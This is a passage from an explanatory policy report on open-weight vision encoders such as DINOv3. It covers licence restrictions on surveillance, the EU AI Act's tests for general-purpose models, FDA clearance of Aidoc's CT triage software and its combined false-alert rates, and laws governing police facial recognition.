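| Google's current health models | Allowed with any required approval | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden without customers' consent |
| REMEDIS | Research only | Forbidden | Research only | Forbidden |

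Only the terms for Google's current health models both allow triage and forbid all three kinds of surveillance. But these models specialise in medicine, so surveillance vendors have little reason to want them. DINOv3 would be much more useful to a vendor and has weaker restrictions.

Meta could write a licence that forbids identifying people at a distance without their consent and expressly allows diagnosis. It might be able to apply these terms to DINOv3 without waiting for its next model. The DINOv3 licence lets Meta change the terms with immediate effect for anyone who continues to use the model, provided the new terms are "similar in spirit" to the old ones. But a ban on live face recognition might be too large a change to qualify.

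Supporters of police use would object that a legislature, not a technology company, should decide which tools a lawful police force may have. They could point to the wanted people London police have arrested with the help of face recognition. This is a good argument against letting Meta make the final decision for a whole country. But Meta's refusal would not be the final decision, since police can buy specialised systems from other companies.

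### Enforcing a use restriction

A licence restriction depends on someone noticing a breach and acting on it. Meta can most easily notice users who follow its other rules, because they display "Built with DINOv3" on a website or acknowledge the model in a paper. It has no such clue if a vendor hides its use of DINOv3. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, tools for tracking whether people obey such licences are "urgently needed".

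The developer then decides whether to act. The RAIL Initiative leaves this decision entirely to the licensor. Meta can end a user's licence, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. Meta can also take a dispute to the courts of California, which could order the user to stop or to pay damages.

A person wrongly stopped by police has no contract with Meta and probably can't make it enforce the licence. They would generally have to sue the police or the vendor under other laws. Meta has little financial reason to sue, because it gives DINOv3 away and would struggle to show that a breach had cost it money. Whether copyright protects model weights is also unsettled, which could weaken a case against someone who got a copy from a third party and never agreed to the terms.

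#### Derived models

Most products will contain an adapted model instead of the original, so a restriction has little effect if it doesn't apply to fine-tuned versions. Under Apache 2.0, developers can choose their own terms for their changes. RAILs let them choose any licence that forbids the same uses. DINOv3 derivatives must stay under Meta's terms, although the developer owns the modifications.

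It is less clear what happens to a derived model when Meta ends a licence. The user must delete the "DINO Materials", which the licence defines as materials that Meta distributed. A fine-tuned model contains an altered copy of Meta's weights, so Meta could argue that the user must delete it too. A smaller model trained to imitate DINOv3 contains no such copy, and the licence does not specify whether it counts as a derivative.

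Google's health terms leave less room for dispute. Their definition of derivatives includes models that imitate the original, and a user who loses the licence must delete them along with the original. The definition excludes a model's outputs, so the user could apparently keep a database of embeddings, but could not add new people to it or compare new pictures with it without the encoder.

#### Enforcement in practice

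No developer appears to have sued anyone for using a vision model for surveillance in breach of its licence. Enforcement against users of hosted services is easier to find. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to work on code for a social media surveillance tool. The tool appeared to run on Llama, Meta's open-weight language model. OpenAI could close the accounts, but neither company could switch off a copy of Llama on someone else's computer.

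The RAIL Initiative argues that restrictions deter misuse even without active enforcement, because the licensor could always decide to enforce them. It also accepts that deterrence may not be enough. The argument is most convincing for large companies with lawyers who check licences, including some vendors of police technology. A stalker or a secretive agency is much less likely to care. An unclear licence can therefore deter a careful hospital from a harmless use and still fail to prevent the misuse it was written to prevent.

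### The argument for open weights

Supporters of openness say it helps hospitals that can't afford to build models from scratch. *Health AI Developer Foundations* (2024) describes obstacles beyond the cost of labelled images and computers: privacy rules limit sharing between institutions, images of underrepresented groups are scarce, and preparing scans for training often takes specialist knowledge.

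A free encoder removes much of this burden. Google calls its health models "open-weight, not open-source" because it does not publish all the code that produced them. But developers can run the models on a local server, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*. A small hospital that does this pays no fee for each scan.

Openness also helps outsiders find problems. Sony and colleagues could test general-purpose models on faces, and Bajar and colleagues could test them on brain scans, because they could obtain embeddings from the models. The owner of a hosted service could block such tests, or replace the model afterwards and make the results hard to check. Meta's ban on reverse engineering DINOv3 may prohibit little in practice, since Meta publishes the model's weights and code itself, but it could still discourage a cautious university from probing the model.

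Critics can reply that hospitals and independent researchers need access but the general public does not. An application system could approve hospitals and researchers and refuse surveillance vendors. REMEDIS shows that such a system is workable, but its terms forbid use in patient care, which can deprive patients of the model's benefits. Small clinics and researchers in poorer countries may also find it harder to get approval than well-known universities. A better system would allow clinical products once regulators have approved them, and would publish how many applicants it refuses and why.

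How strong the case is for releasing or restricting a model depends on what that model adds to those already available. Pathology laboratories would lose little if DINOv3 were closed, because UNI does better on tissue slides. The loss could be greater in thyroid imaging, where there are few medical encoders to choose from. Surveillance vendors would also lose little, because they already have DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP2 and specialised face recognition. Before releasing its next model, a developer could test it on gait recognition, person matching and video search as well as medical tasks. If the model greatly improves surveillance but adds little to medicine, the developer has a good reason to restrict it.

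When the tests are inconclusive, it makes sense to begin with access on application. The developer can open the model later, as Meta did when it loosened DINOv2's licence, but can't take back an open release. Patients whose hospitals can't get access to the model in the meantime miss out on its benefits, so the developer should set a date for reviewing the decision.

### The law that applies before anyone adapts the model

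Law partly constrains the developer's choices. Copyright and data protection law can apply to the training images, and trade controls can limit where the developer sends the model. Medical device law matters mainly once a company declares a medical purpose. The EU's AI Act, originally adopted in 2024, is the law with rules specifically for general-purpose models.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose AI models by capability, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's dates.

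| Part of the Act | Example | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Some real-time identification by police in public places | 2 February 2025; new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | Large language models | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | Marking AI-generated pictures | 2 August 2026; some existing systems had until 2 December 2026 |
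| High-risk uses listed in the Act | Biometrics, employment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No specific rules |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

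Companies can gain more time by selling early. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that if a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that type and model without the new duties as long as the design stays the same. For example, a face recognition system that reaches shops in November 2027 could benefit. A significant design change after the deadline would bring in all the duties, and replacing the system's encoder would probably count as one.

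The AI Act's risk tiers apply to systems, such as a product that reads mammograms or a camera that checks faces against a watchlist. An encoder like DINOv3 is, on its own, a model. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers companies that supply AI systems or general-purpose AI models. So before anyone builds DINOv3 into a product, the Act's duties for developers apply to Meta only if DINOv3 meets the legal definition of a general-purpose AI model.

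#### Whether DINOv3 meets the definition

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set two tests for a general-purpose model. Training must have used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The model must also be able to generate language, or produce images or video from text.

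The Commission offers two ways to estimate training compute. One multiplies the hours of chip use by the chip's top speed and the share of that speed it actually achieves. In an example with H100 chips, the Commission uses a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second and a share of 50%. With these values and the 61,440 hours that Siméoni and colleagues report, the result for DINOv3 is:

61,440 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

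The other method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens the model processes in training, and then by six. For DINOv3, a token is roughly one small patch of an image. The model has 6.7 billion parameters and processed 3.7 million tokens in each of a million training steps:

6 × 6.7 × 10⁹ × 3.7 × 10¹² ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

Both estimates put DINOv3 just above the threshold, but neither is conclusive. The first would fall below 10²³ FLOP if the chips ran at less than about 46% of their top speed. It is also within 30% of the threshold, and the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. The second uses a formula for large language models, which may not fit an image encoder well. DINOv2 is well below the threshold. Oquab and colleagues report 22,000 GPU-hours for its largest version, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP using the Commission's values for the older A100 chip.

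The second test is easier to apply. DINOv3, CLIP and SAM 3 all fail it because none of them outputs language or pictures. DINOv3 outputs embeddings, CLIP compares pictures with existing text, and SAM 3 outputs outlines of objects.

However, the Commission treats the tests only as a guide, so a model that fails them can, in exceptional cases, still be general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and performs a wide range of distinct tasks well. Meta's own researchers present DINOv3 as a universal visual encoder. The Act's introduction also states that models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained on a lot of data with self-supervision (learning without human labels), which closely describes DINOv3.

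The Commission's examples leave it unclear whether DINOv3 is a general-purpose model. One example is a weather model that used ten times the threshold amount of compute but can't generate language or pictures. The Commission treats the model's narrow range of tasks as confirmation that it is not general-purpose. DINOv3 has a wider range, and developers use it on images from X-rays to aerial photographs. However, the Commission chose its second test because it thinks language gives a model an unusually wide range of abilities, and DINOv3 can't answer a question or write a report. The Commission would therefore probably not classify DINOv3 as general-purpose, but its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide differently.

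#### What would change if it did

If the court included DINOv3, Meta would have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It would also have to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, unless the open-source exemption applied. DINOv3 came out on 14 August 2025, 12 days after these duties began, so Meta would not get the extension to August 2027 that the Act gives older models. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

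DINOv3's licence might not qualify for the exemption. The Commission generally expects an open-source licence to allow use for any purpose, but accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on use in weapons or a carefully written ban on tracking people in public could meet this condition. The application form could be a problem, however, because the Commission treats a requirement to hand over personal data as a kind of payment unless the developer uses the data only for security.

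None of these duties would require Meta to find out whether DINOv3 helps people carry out surveillance. The Act requires risk assessments only for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training DINOv3 took about 1% of that. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, but only if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

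Companies that adapt DINOv3 would rarely take on the model duties. Under the guidelines, they normally do so only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, or about 20,000 H100-hours for DINOv3. By comparison, NeuroVFM, the brain scan encoder from Michigan, took under 1,000 GPU-hours to train from scratch. Most hospitals and surveillance vendors that fine-tune DINOv3 will stay far below the limit, so the law will regulate them through the products they build and how people use those products.

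## Approving the diagnostic use

A company that wants to sell diagnostic imaging software in the United States usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever licence covers the encoder inside it. In January 2026, the FDA cleared software from the Israeli company Aidoc that checks abdominal CT scans for urgent problems such as appendicitis. The software detects all the newly cleared conditions using one foundation model, CARE. A foundation model is a pretrained model that developers reuse for many tasks. CARE is a medical model, but a company that built a product on DINOv3 would have to take the same steps.

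### Why the FDA approves the product and not the encoder

The FDA first looks at a product's intended use, meaning the purpose its maker declares. DINOv3 has no declared medical purpose, so it is not a medical device. If a company fine-tunes it and sells the result as a tool for finding appendicitis, the tool is a medical device and the company has to show that it works. The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to a passage quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics.

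An encoder has no sensitivity or false positive rate until someone adds a classifier, sets a threshold and chooses which patients to scan. Its performance also varies by task. DINOv3 roughly matched a medical model on chest X-rays but did much worse on tissue slides, so a single verdict on the encoder would be wrong for one of those tasks.

Medical approval can protect patients from a bad product without addressing surveillance. For example, the FDA can refuse an appendicitis tool that misses too many cases, but its review doesn't cover what the same encoder adds to gait recognition.

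The wording of the intended use also affects what the maker has to prove. Aidoc declared that its software is for triage, which means flagging a scan so that a specialist looks at it sooner. Radiologists still read every scan, and the software doesn't move unflagged scans down the queue, so a patient whose case it misses should wait no longer than they would have without it. A tool that claimed to diagnose appendicitis would need different tests.

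The FDA cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which has a different purpose, in September 2026. It marks the location of suspected abnormalities in four categories, including nodules and problems in the space around the lungs, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). DeepHealth trained its foundation model on chest X-rays, so we cannot tell from this clearance or Aidoc's whether a model trained on everyday photographs would be cleared.

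### Choosing a pathway

The FDA has three main pathways for devices that need its permission.

| Pathway | Usual case | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already legally on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to it |
| De Novo | A new type of device with low or moderate risk | General rules and rules for that type can keep it reasonably safe and effective |
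| Premarket approval | A high-risk device | The device itself is reasonably safe and effective, usually with clinical studies |

By the end of 2025, the FDA's public list had 1,430 devices that use AI, of which 1,376 (96%) had come through the 510(k) pathway and 76.5% were radiology devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The list had passed 1,600 devices by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026).

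Nobody can easily count how many of these devices use a foundation model. The FDA says on its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that it will explore ways to identify and tag those that do, and it asks companies to mention the technology in their public summaries. The page's list is incomplete because the FDA finds devices mainly by searching those summaries for AI-related terms.

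Aidoc used the 510(k) pathway and chose its own earlier software as the comparison device, or predicate. That software, which the FDA (2025) had cleared the previous May, detects aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. Such a tear looks nothing like appendicitis, but Aidoc argued that both products flag urgent conditions on CT scans and use modules fine-tuned from a locked foundation model, meaning one whose weights don't change during use. The FDA accepted the comparison, but Aidoc still had to test the software on every new finding.

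### The evidence for Aidoc's software

The clearance covered 11 new findings, bringing the total to 14, as Hall (2026) reports in *FDA Clears CT-Based AI Triage Platform from Aidoc*. The FDA (2026) published Aidoc's summary of the evidence with the clearance letter. For each new finding, Aidoc ran the software on 280 stored scans, about half of which showed the finding. Aidoc used many scans for more than one finding, so the study included only 1,769 scans, from six US sites. Three senior radiologists decided what each scan really showed.

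Aidoc's preset goals were an AUC above 0.95 and sensitivity and specificity of at least 80%. The software met them for all 11 findings, with a mean sensitivity of 97% and a mean specificity of 98%. The lowest sensitivity was 94%, for kidney stones that block the flow of urine. The software took 45 seconds on average to send an alert, compared with 10.7 seconds for the predicate, but that is still fast enough to be useful if a scan would otherwise wait in a queue.

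These results are good, but they come from stored scans and don't show that doctors treated anyone sooner or that patients did better. The test scans differed from the training scans "in time or center", so some may have come from hospitals that had also supplied training data. Other medical models have lost accuracy when researchers moved them to new hospitals.

The summary lists how many men and women were in the test and which companies made the scanners, but not how accurate the software was for each group. The FDA warns that such summaries leave out most of what a company may submit, so its reviewers may have seen these figures, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the software can't find them in the summary. The summary's conclusion also mistakenly describes both products as tools for finding pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), which should slightly worry a careful buyer.

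### How false alerts add up

A specificity of 98% means about two false alerts for every 100 scans without the finding. But the software checks each scan for 11 findings, and each check can go wrong. For a scan with none of them, the expected number of false alerts is the sum of the 11 false positive rates:

1.5% + 4.3% + 2.2% + 3.7% + 3.1% + 4.0% + 0.7% + 1.4% + 1.4% + 0.7% + 3.6% = 26.6%

That is 266 false alerts per 1,000 such scans. If the errors are independent, about 24% of these scans would have at least one false alert (one minus the product of the 11 specificities). If the errors overlapped as much as possible, the share would be only 4.3%, the highest false-alert rate for any single finding. The three findings that the FDA had cleared earlier would add more false alerts.

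Aidoc also tested four other threshold settings. The next table compares the default with the two extremes by applying Aidoc's figures to 1,000 scans. It assumes that each of the 11 findings is present in 1% of the scans, which makes 110 cases in all. The 1% is invented, and real rates will differ between findings and between hospitals.

| Setting | Cases flagged | Cases missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
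|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 108 | 2 | 782 | 12% |
| Default | 107 | 3 | 263 | 29% |
| Most specific | 101 | 9 | 35 | 75% |

At the default setting, most alerts in this example are wrong even though the software is very accurate on each finding. The strictest setting would spare radiologists more than 200 false alerts but miss about six more cases. The figures for this setting are also the least certain. For several findings, it produced no false alerts on about 140 healthy comparisons, but with so few comparisons the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 3%.

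The results for the predicate device, the aortic dissection software, are similar. Innolitics lists a sensitivity of 92.7% and a specificity of 92.8%, but a positive predictive value of only 24.7%. These figures are consistent with about one scan in 40 showing a dissection.

A single false triage alert does fairly little harm, since it usually just leads a radiologist to look at a scan earlier than necessary. The larger risk is that staff stop taking alerts seriously. Aidoc's goals applied to each finding separately and did not limit the combined number of false alerts. A product with exactly 80% specificity on all 11 findings would have met the specificity goal, but if its errors were independent, it would have raised at least one false alert on 91% of scans with none of those findings. A regulator reviewing software that detects many findings should ask for the combined false alert rate,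 and a hospital should measure that rate on its own scans before turning on alerts for every finding.

### When the encoder changes

A product built on downloaded weights keeps the same encoder until its maker replaces it. If the product sends scans to a model on another company's servers, that company can change the model without the maker's knowledge. The maker can reduce this risk with a contract that keeps the model version fixed, and can send the same stored scans every night to check whether the embeddings have changed.

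When the maker replaces a shared encoder, it has to retrain and retest the classifiers for every finding that depends on it, because the new encoder produces different embeddings. Performance could improve on average but drop for one finding, such as blocked blood supply to the bowel, where a delay can kill. So although sharing an encoder makes it cheaper to add new findings, it also makes updates riskier.

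Under the 510(k) rules, a maker needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can avoid some repeat filings with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be good enough. If the FDA approves the plan with the original product, the maker can later make those changes without filing again. For a new encoder, a sensible plan would require testing performance on every finding and block the update if performance on any finding fell below its threshold.

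Aidoc's January clearance had no change plan, according to the database entry *K252970 BriefCase-Triage*. A month later, Aidoc received a separate clearance for software covering four more CT findings, such as a collapsed lung. That filing took 101 days and had no change plan either, according to *K253578 BriefCase-Triage*.

### Monitoring after the sale

US device makers must report serious harm linked to their products and investigate faults. These rules work best when someone notices the fault. If the software fails to flag a case of appendicitis and a radiologist finds it an hour later, the hospital may treat the delay as an ordinary wait rather than a software error.

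Suppose a hospital does 1,000 abdominal scans a month and 1% show appendicitis, or about 120 cases a year. If the software's sensitivity falls from 98% to 88%, the number of missed cases will rise from about two a year to about 14, and an audit should catch the change. A hospital a tenth of the size will see about 12 cases a year, and its misses will rise from probably none to one or two, which it could easily mistake for bad luck.

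Small hospitals therefore need to pool their results. In *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), the American College of Radiology recommends that makers of any devices exempted from review join an independent national registry. The college notes that US radiology practices receive no dedicated payment for checking AI tools. The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to address resource barriers and focus on higher-risk devices, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*.

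### The FDA's plans for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images. Software that feeds DINOv3 embeddings to a language model to draft a radiology report would be generative, but a classifier that runs on those embeddings isn't. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has not yet authorised any generative device, but it has given "breakthrough" status to Aidoc's work on drafting reports from chest X-rays.

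In its paper, the FDA proposes judging risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing someone's action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Advice that directs someone's action still counts as directive if the software adds "talk to your doctor." The second axis is how bad the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. Advice about a cream for poison ivy ranks low here, while advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, even though both are only information.

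The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for clear criteria and worked examples. The Chamber, a business federation, fears that a small difference in how a maker describes a product could lead to a much larger regulatory burden. This concern is reasonable for imaging, because a radiologist may do the same thing after reading an informative output that describes a shadow on an X-ray as after reading a directive one that recommends a CT scan. The law firm Covington adds in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA hasn't explained how the axes relate to its existing risk classes or how much evidence each position would require.

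The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch captures only one version of the software. The firm sells regulatory services to device makers, who would save money up front. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, also welcomes more monitoring, but she told MedTech Dive that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The trade makes sense only if monitoring is compulsory and the FDA can quickly withdraw a product that fails, because otherwise patients take on the uncertainty and may get nothing in return.

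For products built on another company's model, the FDA suggests a voluntary "master file" in which the model's developer could confidentially describe the model's training data, known weaknesses and update plans. Device makers could then refer to the file. The FDA would still evaluate the finished device, "not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A master file would help most with closed models. Meta already publishes DINOv3's weights and training method, but it could still add tests on medical images and warn device makers about errors it finds.

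The FDA says that *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance, so its contents are not yet policy. Public comments closed on 19 October.

### The European route

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, approval also depends on the finished product and its declared purpose. For most diagnostic software, the maker hires a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, to assess the product's clinical evidence and the maker's quality controls. If the product passes, the maker can add the CE mark and sell the product throughout the EU. Software that informs diagnosis falls into at least the second-lowest of four main risk classes, and into a higher one if a mistake could cause serious harm or death.

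An EU maker has to present a clinical evaluation of its own device and doesn't need a predicate. The evaluation can sometimes use data from an equivalent device. EU buyers often see less of the evidence than US buyers do, because the EU requires public summaries of safety and performance only for implants and the highest-risk devices.

From 2 August 2028, AI devices that need assessment by a notified body will also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties. These include checking the quality of training data, automatically recording the system's operation and arranging for human oversight. The Act has a rough equivalent of the American change plan, since a change that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification. A new encoder could be exempt in this way if the maker had specified it well enough, but that will be difficult if the encoder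 doesn't exist yet.

### The complaint that approval is too slow

In October 2025, the radiology AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some products from the 510(k) process. A company with one clearance could then sell related tools without a new filing if it monitored their performance and trained users. Harrison.ai argues that Americans have access to fewer AI findings than patients in Europe and Asia, as Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. DeepHealth's model fits this pattern, since the European version was already analysing more than 2.8 million examinations a year when the FDA cleared the American one.

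Having fewer tools available does not necessarily make patients less healthy, because some of the extra European tools may add little. The FDA's review also explains only part of the delay. It took 112 days for Aidoc's 11 findings, or about ten days per finding. Collecting 280 suitable scans for each finding and having senior radiologists label them may well have taken longer, and a responsible maker would need to do much of that work even without a 510(k).

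The FDA rejected the petition in April 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency had examined several years of filings under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis and had put every one on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the filings came from companies with earlier clearances. This is strong evidence against treating one clearance as proof that a company will test its next product properly. But if every applicant runs into problems, the FDA may also be failing to explain what it wants, and clearer instructions would save time without lowering the standard.

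The FDA also rejected the idea that radiologists would readily notice when a tool went wrong. After a suspicious mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a true alert from a false one without a biopsy. 康 (2026) reports in the Taiwanese news article *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* that a final order confirmed the refusal on 17 September.

### The complaint that the evidence is thin

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Lunde found links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, for 34 devices (2.5%). Twelve devices had posted results, and three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or return to hospital.

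The count probably misses some research. A hospital may register a trial without using the product's commercial name, for example. The FDA's list also includes software for managing and processing images, for which a trial measuring deaths would make little sense. Even if Lunde missed nine out of ten outcome studies, though, only about 2% of the devices would have one.

Part of the reason is that the 510(k) pathway doesn't usually require studies of patient outcomes. Aidoc had to show that its software finds appendicitis on a scan, and a competitor that paid for an outcome trial would get the same clearance. The trial might persuade hospitals to buy the competitor's product, but Aidoc could then benefit from the evidence that this type of software works.

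Both complaints can be right, because a maker may spend a lot of money proving accuracy without showing hospitals whether patients will benefit. With products that detect many findings, it is possible to get better evidence for less money. A hospital group could switch on Aidoc's software at randomly chosen sites and measure how long patients with any of the 14 findings waited for treatment, how many had complications and how many false alerts the staff received. One trial would test the whole product, as the Swedish mammography trial did for breast screening, though it might still be too small to show a benefit for the rarest findings.

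### Use without approval

Researchers don't need FDA clearance to run a model on stored scans or in a silent trial like the University of Michigan's. A study that lets the software influence care needs ethical review and may need the FDA's permission, but the product doesn't have to be cleared for sale first.

Doctors can also use a cleared product in ways the FDA never reviewed. The FDA cleared Aidoc's software only for triage in adults. A hospital might run it on a 15-year-old's scan, or an emergency doctor might treat the lack of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong. Aidoc's 97% sensitivity wouldn't justify either decision. The American College of Radiology warns that vague descriptions of the intended user have sometimes encouraged people without the right training to use a device. It wants makers of exempted devices to supply them only to sites with a training programme.

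General-purpose chatbots are another gap in regulation. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's oversight. A patient can upload an X-ray to one and may get an answer that looks like a radiologist's report, even though no regulator has tested the chatbot for that purpose.

Tools that hospitals build for themselves are harder to classify. The FDA concentrates on products that companies sell, and it seldom reviews software that a hospital makes for its own patients. The EU lets hospitals make and use their own devices without a CE mark under certain conditions. One is that no equivalent product on the market can meet their patients' needs. Hospitals also can't manufacture these devices on an industrial scale or pass them to another organisation.

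General-purpose encoders are likely to make hospital-built tools more common, because a small team can download DINOv3 and train a classifier on a few hundred local scans. This could help patients with conditions too rare to interest a company. It could also lead hospitals to use poorly tested tools that no outsider has reviewed. A hospital can reduce that risk by testing the tool on new patients without using the results in their care, having people outside the development team check the results, and publishing the same figures Aidoc had to give the FDA.

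## Restricting and overseeing the surveillance use

Medical regulators decide whether a company may sell a diagnostic tool, but few countries require similar approval for police cameras. Control depends mainly on laws about when, where and against whom police may use the cameras, and on someone outside the force who checks that they comply. These laws can apply whichever model the system uses, so a legislature can still act after a developer has released the model's weights.

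### What a law should settle

| Point | What the law should state | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which crimes or emergencies justify a search | Spread to minor or unrelated matters |
| Place and time | Where cameras may run, for how long and on what grounds | Permanent scanning of a whole city |
| Watchlist | Who may be on it, and when names come off | Checks on people whom police have no reason to seek |
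| Prior authorisation | Who must approve a use, and how far the approval extends | Personal or speculative searches |
| Testing | Independent tests of accuracy and bias at the threshold police will use | Discovering a fault on the public |
| Supporting evidence | What officers need besides a match before an arrest | Jailing someone for resembling a suspect |
| Retention | When police must delete faces, embeddings and search results | A record of everyone's movements |
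| Logs | Who searched for whom, when and why | Misuse that nobody can trace |
| Public reporting | Faces scanned, alerts, errors, arrests and costs | Claims of success that nobody can check |
| Remedies | How people learn of a search, and who can order police to stop | Unlawful use that lasts for years |

In Britain, the stated purpose of live facial recognition has widened. Ministers and police have mostly defended it as a way to catch serious offenders, but government documents now describe using it for administrative immigration enforcement, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in the UK, warns that mistakes in official records could cause the system to flag people wrongly.

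In 2020, the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Ed Bridges brought the case after the force used its cameras near him on a shopping street and at a protest. The judges found that the force's rules gave officers too much freedom to choose where the cameras went and whom to put on the watchlist. They also held that the force had not done enough to meet its duty to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, though they didn't find that it was biased.

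Private companies can skip testing too. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition against shoplifters without testing its accuracy. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for security.

Approval and logs mainly guard against misuse by people who already have access. Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026) lists a former Florida deputy accused of running over 100 searches on his wife, and a former police employee who received probation after 2,000 database abuses. A random check of 1% of searches would have included, on average, about 20 of those 2,000.

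The approval should also limit how many cameras and days a search covers. Suppose 10,000 cameras each record 1,000 faces a day, and an officer searches 30 days of footage for one suspect. The software makes 300 million comparisons. If one in a million produces a false match, the search returns about 300 wrong faces. If the approval covers only 20 cameras for two days, the software makes 40,000 comparisons, and the expected number of false matches falls to 0.04.

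A face recognition match should never be enough for an arrest. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after one wrongly linked him to a theft from a shop. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that officers would no longer arrest people solely because of a match.

A case in Austria shows why people need to know that police have searched for them. Police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna in 2023 and compared his face with more than 600,000 in a database. They opened a criminal investigation and later dropped it. epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* explains that he discovered the search only because he asked to see his data. The organisation filed his complaint, and the regulator ruled the search unlawful. Police had relied on a law written for fingerprint records, and their safeguards were internal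 rules rather than legal ones.

### How five jurisdictions compare

The table covers police use, except in China, where the 2025 rules mainly restrict other organisations.

| Jurisdiction | Status | Purposes | Who approves | Retention | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Ban with exceptions since February 2025 | Victims and missing people, serious threats, suspects in listed crimes | Court or independent authority | National law; seven days for images in Italy | Regulators, courts, yearly reports |
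| England and Wales | New law only proposed | Law enforcement and some safeguarding | At present, a senior police officer | At present, the Met deletes non-matches at once | Proposed watchdog that could seek an injunction |
| Hong Kong | In use since 16 November 2026 | Crime, missing people, public order, national security | Police inspector or above | Footage 31 days; recognition data 180 days | Privacy Commissioner |
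| United States | No general federal law | Depends on state and city | Depends on state and city | Depends on state and city | Courts and some city councils |
| China | Rules in force since June 2025 | Public security in public places; specific, necessary purposes elsewhere | No general outside approval | No longer than the purpose needs | Internet regulator and police |

#### The European Union

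The EU's AI Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places. The ban covers gait and body shape as well as faces, so a vendor can't avoid it by building a gait system on DINOv2. The European Commission lists it among nine prohibited practices, along with building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage.

There are three exceptions. Police may use the technology to look for particular victims of crimes such as kidnapping, or for missing people. They may also use it to prevent a specific, imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. Finally, they may use it to find suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, including murder, rape and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

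A member state has to pass its own law before its police can use an exception. Police then need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if refused they must stop and delete the results. The search has to target specific people. A London-style deployment with around 18,000 people on the watchlist would be very hard to fit within these limits.

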